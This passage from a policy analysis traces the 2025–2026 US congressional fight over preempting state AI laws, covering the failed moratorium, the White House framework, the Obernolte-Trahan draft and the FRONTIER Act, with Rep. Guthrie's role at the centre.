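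Critics also object on practical grounds that nobody yet knows which AI rules work, and that states can find out at lower risk than the whole country can. In a 3 June letter, more than 260 state legislators called states "laboratories of democracy" and warned that the ban would "freeze policy innovation", according to MeriTalk. On 27 June, 17 Republican governors used the same phrase when they asked congressional leaders to drop the provision. They wrote that people would be at risk until basic safety rules took effect, Privacy Daily reported. MacKenzie, in *GOP State Lawmakers Push Back on AI Law Moratorium*, lists eight Republican legislators from six states, including Tennessee, Utah and Ohio, who held a press conference against it.

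Other conservatives worried mainly about particular groups of people. Vanderbilt Law School quotes Blackburn telling the Senate that the states were the ones "protecting our entertainers". Greene said that AI would replace jobs in Georgia and that "people are going to go hungry" if the state could not pass laws to protect them. The Institute for Family Studies warned that the ban would override state laws against AI-generated child pornography. That warning was overstated for the House text, which kept criminal penalties, but more plausible for the Senate version that dropped the criminal exception.

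### The Commerce Clause reply

Guthrie answered the federalism objection with his Commerce Clause argument that AI is interstate business and so a matter for Congress. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, similarly told Fortune (2025) that "AI doesn't understand state borders". Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, stressed at the June hearing that states could still pass AI laws, but this was little help to states that wanted to enforce them.

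Adam Thierer of R Street made the fuller case to a House subcommittee on the same day as Guthrie's September remarks. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025), he argued that the founders gave Congress this power to remove state barriers to trade. He said that splitting the market by state does particular damage to AI products because they become cheaper and more useful as more people use them.

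He then used the laboratory argument against its proponents. A state's experiment is supposed to affect only that state, but a developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so it will build to the strictest large state's rules. California had almost 50 AI measures pending and New York more than 130. If either state effectively sets the rule for everyone, a state that wants lighter regulation cannot test that approach.

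This argument works well for rules about building AI models but less well for rules about how people use them. A Tennessee court can stop someone from selling a cloned voice in Tennessee without changing what is allowed in Texas, and a city can ban rent-setting software without changing the rules elsewhere. Thierer partly accepted this distinction. His testimony proposed overriding state rules on the most advanced models and state requirements for bias audits, while letting states keep policing harmful uses through general laws. That proposal is much narrower than the House ban, although he still treated another moratorium as an option.

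Courts can already strike down state laws that burden interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has not acted. Thierer did not want Congress to wait for the courts, and *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) gives him some support. In that case, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork sold in the state, although most of the affected farms were elsewhere. A company that wants relief from California's AI rules may therefore need Congress to act. But the fact that the commerce power allows Congress to remove state rules is not a reason to do so before it has written its own.

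The two conservative camps were closer on principle than their language suggested. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming said she was "almost 100% of the time in favor of states' rights" but supported the moratorium, provided Cruz was right that it would spare laws like the ELVIS Act. Steve Daines of Montana said both sides had a good argument. Among opponents, Greene complained that there was no federal AI law yet, which implies that one might have changed her position. Blackburn's 2026 draft bill, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, proposed both safeguards for children and creators and an end to regulatory differences between states.

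Guthrie's allies and critics such as Blackburn and Greene disagreed mostly about which risk to accept while Congress wrote its rules. Vice President JD Vance described both risks in an interview quoted in the Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium*. If Washington does not protect artists, he said, the moratorium would stop states from protecting them too, but "I don't want California's progressive regulations to control artificial intelligence". Guthrie's allies worried more about California's regulations, while Blackburn and Greene worried more about leaving technology companies without rules and wanted federal protections in place before the states gave up any authority.

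## What commentators concluded from the defeat, and what followed

The 99–1 vote exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep the moratorium. Even Ted Cruz voted to remove it, as did Cynthia Lummis and Bernie Moreno, who had both defended it. By then the provision was probably going to lose, so its supporters had little reason to go on record for it. Commentators disagreed about what caused the defeat.

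### Rival readings of the vote

In *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025), Tambudzai Gundani of George Washington University argued that the vote reflected a deeper conflict over federalism. It showed growing discomfort with moving authority over AI to Washington, because states had often been the first to act. Illinois, for example, has required companies since 2008 to get consent before collecting biometric data, and its law led to a $650 million settlement with Facebook over face recognition. Gundani also acknowledged critics' complaint that California's market is big enough for the state to set rules for people who cannot vote there. On this reading, the argument had moved from whether states should regulate AI to how they should share the work with Congress.

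In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (November 2025), the Center for American Progress blamed the defeat on the way Cruz and his staff had fitted the ban to the reconciliation rules. It said the drafting was vague and that repeated rewrites had made the provision reach further than Cruz said it did. It warned opponents not to conclude that nearly every senator was against overriding state AI laws. A later attempt outside reconciliation would need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some Democrats.

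The roll call fits that account, but Blackburn's explanation of her own vote fits it less well. She objected to the missing federal protections rather than the drafting, saying that until Congress passed laws on children's safety and privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". The two are related, though. Reconciliation let Republicans try to pass a ban without Democratic votes, but the Byrd rule would have kept most such protections, and almost any federal standard, out of the same bill.

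Adam Thierer still saw a need for a national framework after the defeat. In his September 2025 testimony to the House, he said AI companies faced the "worst of both worlds", with states adding rules that overlapped or contradicted each other. The R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* also records his proposal for a standing group, led by federal standards bodies, to settle later disputes between federal and state policy. He would have left states in charge of AI in policing, schools and elections. As evidence against heavier regulation, he said 18 of the 25 largest AI companies were American and only two were European. Like Guthrie's comparison of the American and European economies, this doesn't separate the effect of regulation from other differences between the two. Thierer's argument was also about what Congress should do next, and it could be right whatever the reason for the Senate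 vote.

Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, had campaigned against the ban. In March 2026 he told NPR, in *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, that the prospect of shutting out every willing enforcer for a decade had been "really, genuinely scary". He welcomed the White House's newer plan for a national framework as a step in the right direction, but still worried about President Trump's closeness to the AI industry. Skrmetti evidently objected to going years without anyone enforcing rules, and could accept some preemption if Congress put something in place of the state rules.

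These readings imply different outcomes for later proposals. If the reconciliation rules were the main problem, preemption should have done better in an ordinary bill. If the main problem was the lack of federal protections, adding them should have won over some opponents. If states simply did not want to give up their authority, they should have kept resisting either way.

### The defence bill and the executive order

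In November 2025, within five months of the defeat, House Republican leaders considered trying again by adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence policy bill every year, so it attracts proposals that might not pass alone. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, discussed the idea publicly on 17 November, and Trump called for action against state rules the next day.

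Axios, in *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025), called the effort a long shot. The ideas ranged from limited preemption to federal rules modelled on California's main AI law. The leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services committees were wary of putting any of them in the defence bill, and Axios expected the Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas to be hard to persuade.

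The attempt failed even though the Byrd rule does not apply to defence bills, which is some evidence that reconciliation was not the only reason for the first defeat. The comparison is imperfect because Republican leaders were again trying to attach AI policy to a large bill about something else, with little time for debate. Scalise and Trump led the public push, and it is unclear how involved Guthrie was.

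Trump then acted without Congress. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that on 11 December he signed an executive order directing the White House science office to recommend a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. The order also directed federal agencies to challenge state rules and threatened to withhold federal money. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* describes the order as one of the administration's three tactics, along with seeking a preemption law and directly pressuring Republican states such as Florida and Utah.

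Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, faced that pressure. He had proposed a bill to make technology companies more open about how they would protect consumers. The administration sent a one-line memo opposing the bill as "unfixable", he told NPR, and the bill never came to a vote. A White House official told NPR that the White House had never told a state it could not protect children, but did not specifically comment on the memo.

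The order did not require Guthrie's help, but a law was still needed because a president cannot cancel state laws by order, and a federal agency can override them only with authority from Congress. Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission, had suggested that his agency could play a part. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Guthrie's committee, replied at a January 2026 hearing that "Congress has not given the agency that power", as Route Fifty reported in *House hearings highlight AI divides* (2026). Jay Obernolte also said that Congress had to lead.

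### The White House framework

The White House published its four-page recommendations on 20 March 2026. Besides preemption, they covered child safety, data centres' costs to communities, creators' rights and censorship. They also proposed "regulatory sandboxes", in which developers could experiment under relaxed rules. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, noted that the White House told Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) interpreted the recommendations as more a statement of the White House's position than an attempt to advance a bill.

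Guthrie's office wanted to link him to the plan. Asked about the committee's involvement, his spokesman Matt VanHyfte pointed to Guthrie's essay on dominance, deployment and safeguards, and said he would not be surprised if the framework matched Guthrie's beliefs. He called the committee "the tip of the spear" on AI regulation in the House, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

On the same day, Guthrie signed a joint statement with Scalise, Speaker Mike Johnson and the chairmen of the Judiciary and Science committees. They promised to work "across the aisle to enact a national framework" that would give innovators certainty and protect consumers and children (House Judiciary Committee, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*, 2026). They still cited the need to beat China, so Guthrie's reasons had changed less than his method. In May 2025 his committee had approved the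 moratorium without Democratic support, but the new plan openly depended on Democrats.

Reactions to the framework supported Skrmetti's reading more than a purely procedural one. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told NPR that a federal standard would be better than 50 state ones, but that this framework did not "earn the right to replace" the states' work. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, also disliked a patchwork of state laws and wanted strong federal legislation, but said states had to keep their power to pass laws until it existed. Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania, said that Congress "just takes too long".

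Guthrie's committee met that month to consider nine bills on children's online safety and the electricity grid, and he opened the meeting by recalling that he and Pallone had agreed in August 2025 to seek a bipartisan package for children, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*. Axios reported that the committee's version of the Kids Online Safety Act was not acceptable to the Senate. This also mattered for preemption, which the White House hoped to pair with children's safety bills.

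### The Great American AI Act draft

The first detailed bipartisan proposal came from two members of Guthrie's committee. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption before he persuaded Lori Trahan. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the cybersecurity capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. On 4 June 2026 the two released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with support from two more Republicans and two more Democrats.

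The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It left alone state laws on how people use or deploy AI, such as rules on hiring software. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) drew on a document from Trahan's office to identify some of the laws affected:

- A California law, AB 2013, that makes developers publish summaries of their training data would have been preempted.
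- So would part of another California law, SB 942, which deals with watermarks on AI content.
- The safety laws for the most advanced, or "frontier", models in California, New York and Illinois would have been "federalized". State attorneys general could have enforced the new federal standards.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) identified the three frontier laws as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Roll Call found no distinction in the bill between "federalization" and preemption. In practice, "federalization" seems to mean that Congress would replace these laws with similar federal rules, whereas AB 2013 would simply stop applying.

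In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Licensed auditors would have checked each company's compliance twice a year. Companies would have had 15 days to report a serious safety incident and 24 hours to report an imminent danger, and violations could have cost them up to $1 million a day. Zweifel-Keegan compared this with the state laws, which cap total liability for incidents at $1 million to $3 million. He also pointed out that the draft would not have let the government block a model's release.

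This answered the objection, which Guthrie had conceded in September 2025, that the moratorium came with no plan, because the new rules would have arrived together with the preemption. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that would license the auditors, would also have lost its authority after three years, so the states would have regained their powers at about the time federal oversight ended.

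Even so, the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft on the day of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned the current floor of state laws into "a federal ceiling". J.B. Branch of Public Citizen called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*.

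Carson was right about the safety of frontier models, since the draft would have barred states from going beyond the federal rules for three years. Public Citizen's title claims more than the draft supports, because most consumer, employment and child safety laws concern how companies use AI. But the line between developing and using a model isn't always clear. Pennycuick's SAFECHAT Act in Pennsylvania, for instance, requires AI companies to include safeguards against chatbots encouraging self-harm. A court could treat that as a rule about deployed chatbots, or as a rule about development if a company had to retrain its model to comply.

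Resistance from the states was also bipartisan. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that on 16 June, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove the preemption from the draft. This is the best evidence for Gundani's reading, because so many Republicans objected even though the draft was much narrower than the moratorium and offered real federal rules.

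Industry had different complaints. NetChoice, which had applauded the moratorium, broadly supported the new effort but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and worried about trade secrets. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Obernolte and Trahan therefore risked losing Democrats over preemption and losing business support over the duties they had offered in exchange for it. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers doubted the draft would get out of committee.

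Guthrie was encouraging but did not commit himself. On 1 July he said Congress needed a workable AI framework before the end of the year and that a recent bipartisan House proposal could be a good starting point (Whitford 2026, *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*). He almost certainly meant the Obernolte-Trahan draft, which his committee does not appear to have voted on.

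### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. It kept the independent audits, risk plans and incident reports, with requirements that depend on the developer's size. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said the bill would cover only a "handful of companies", based on their spending on AI research and development (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

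The sponsors also narrowed the preemption. The June draft would have preempted every state law specifically about developing AI models, while the FRONTIER Act would preempt state law only on the catastrophic risks that its own federal rules address. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said that states would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement. On that description, the bill would still displace much of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, because they deal with the same risks. California's law on training-data summaries would probably survive, since it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

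The change won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group focused on technology, had objected mainly to the breadth of the June preemption and now backs the bill, according to Trahan's office. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, also had concerns about the draft but called the new bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement archived by Capitol Releases. AVERI has an obvious reason to favor mandatory audits, but Purser also praised the narrower preemption.

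Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected. The group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the remaining preemption and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft, by contrast, had included whistleblower protections. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, conceded that the bill was "not perfect" but wanted something that could pass before the Congress ended.

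The response partly supports both Skrmetti's reading and the Center for American Progress's. Preemption attracted more support once its sponsors offered federal rules in exchange and limited it to the subjects those rules covered. They were also working outside reconciliation, with Democrats involved from the start. But policy groups are easier to win over than 60 senators, and the bill never got far enough to test whether it could win that many.

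Guthrie was not among the sponsors of the bill, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists as H.R. 9925. He does not appear to have taken a public position on it, and his committee does not appear to have voted on it by early December. The apparent lack of a vote is more revealing than his silence, because a chairman largely decides what his committee votes on. He may have doubted that he had the votes, or waited for clearer support from the White House, but he does not seem to have given a reason.

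### After the midterms

The Democratic victory in November 2026 left Guthrie little time as chair. *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) reports that by 23 November, Democrats were preparing to take over his committee. He will lose the chair when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act, will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. As of early December, Congress had not enacted the framework Guthrie wanted.

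The bipartisan deal between Trahan and Obernolte may not survive the change of control either. Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, they would probably work from their own party's AI framework instead. Pallone is the natural candidate to replace Guthrie as chairman.

The FRONTIER Act would set a uniform national standard for the risks it covers. A Democratic majority could instead choose a federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules. The Center for American Progress recommended that approach in November 2025, citing the Clean Air Act, which works the same way. A floor would address Carson's complaint about a federal ceiling. But companies would still have to follow stricter state rules, so they would not have the single national rulebook that Guthrie had sought since May 2025.
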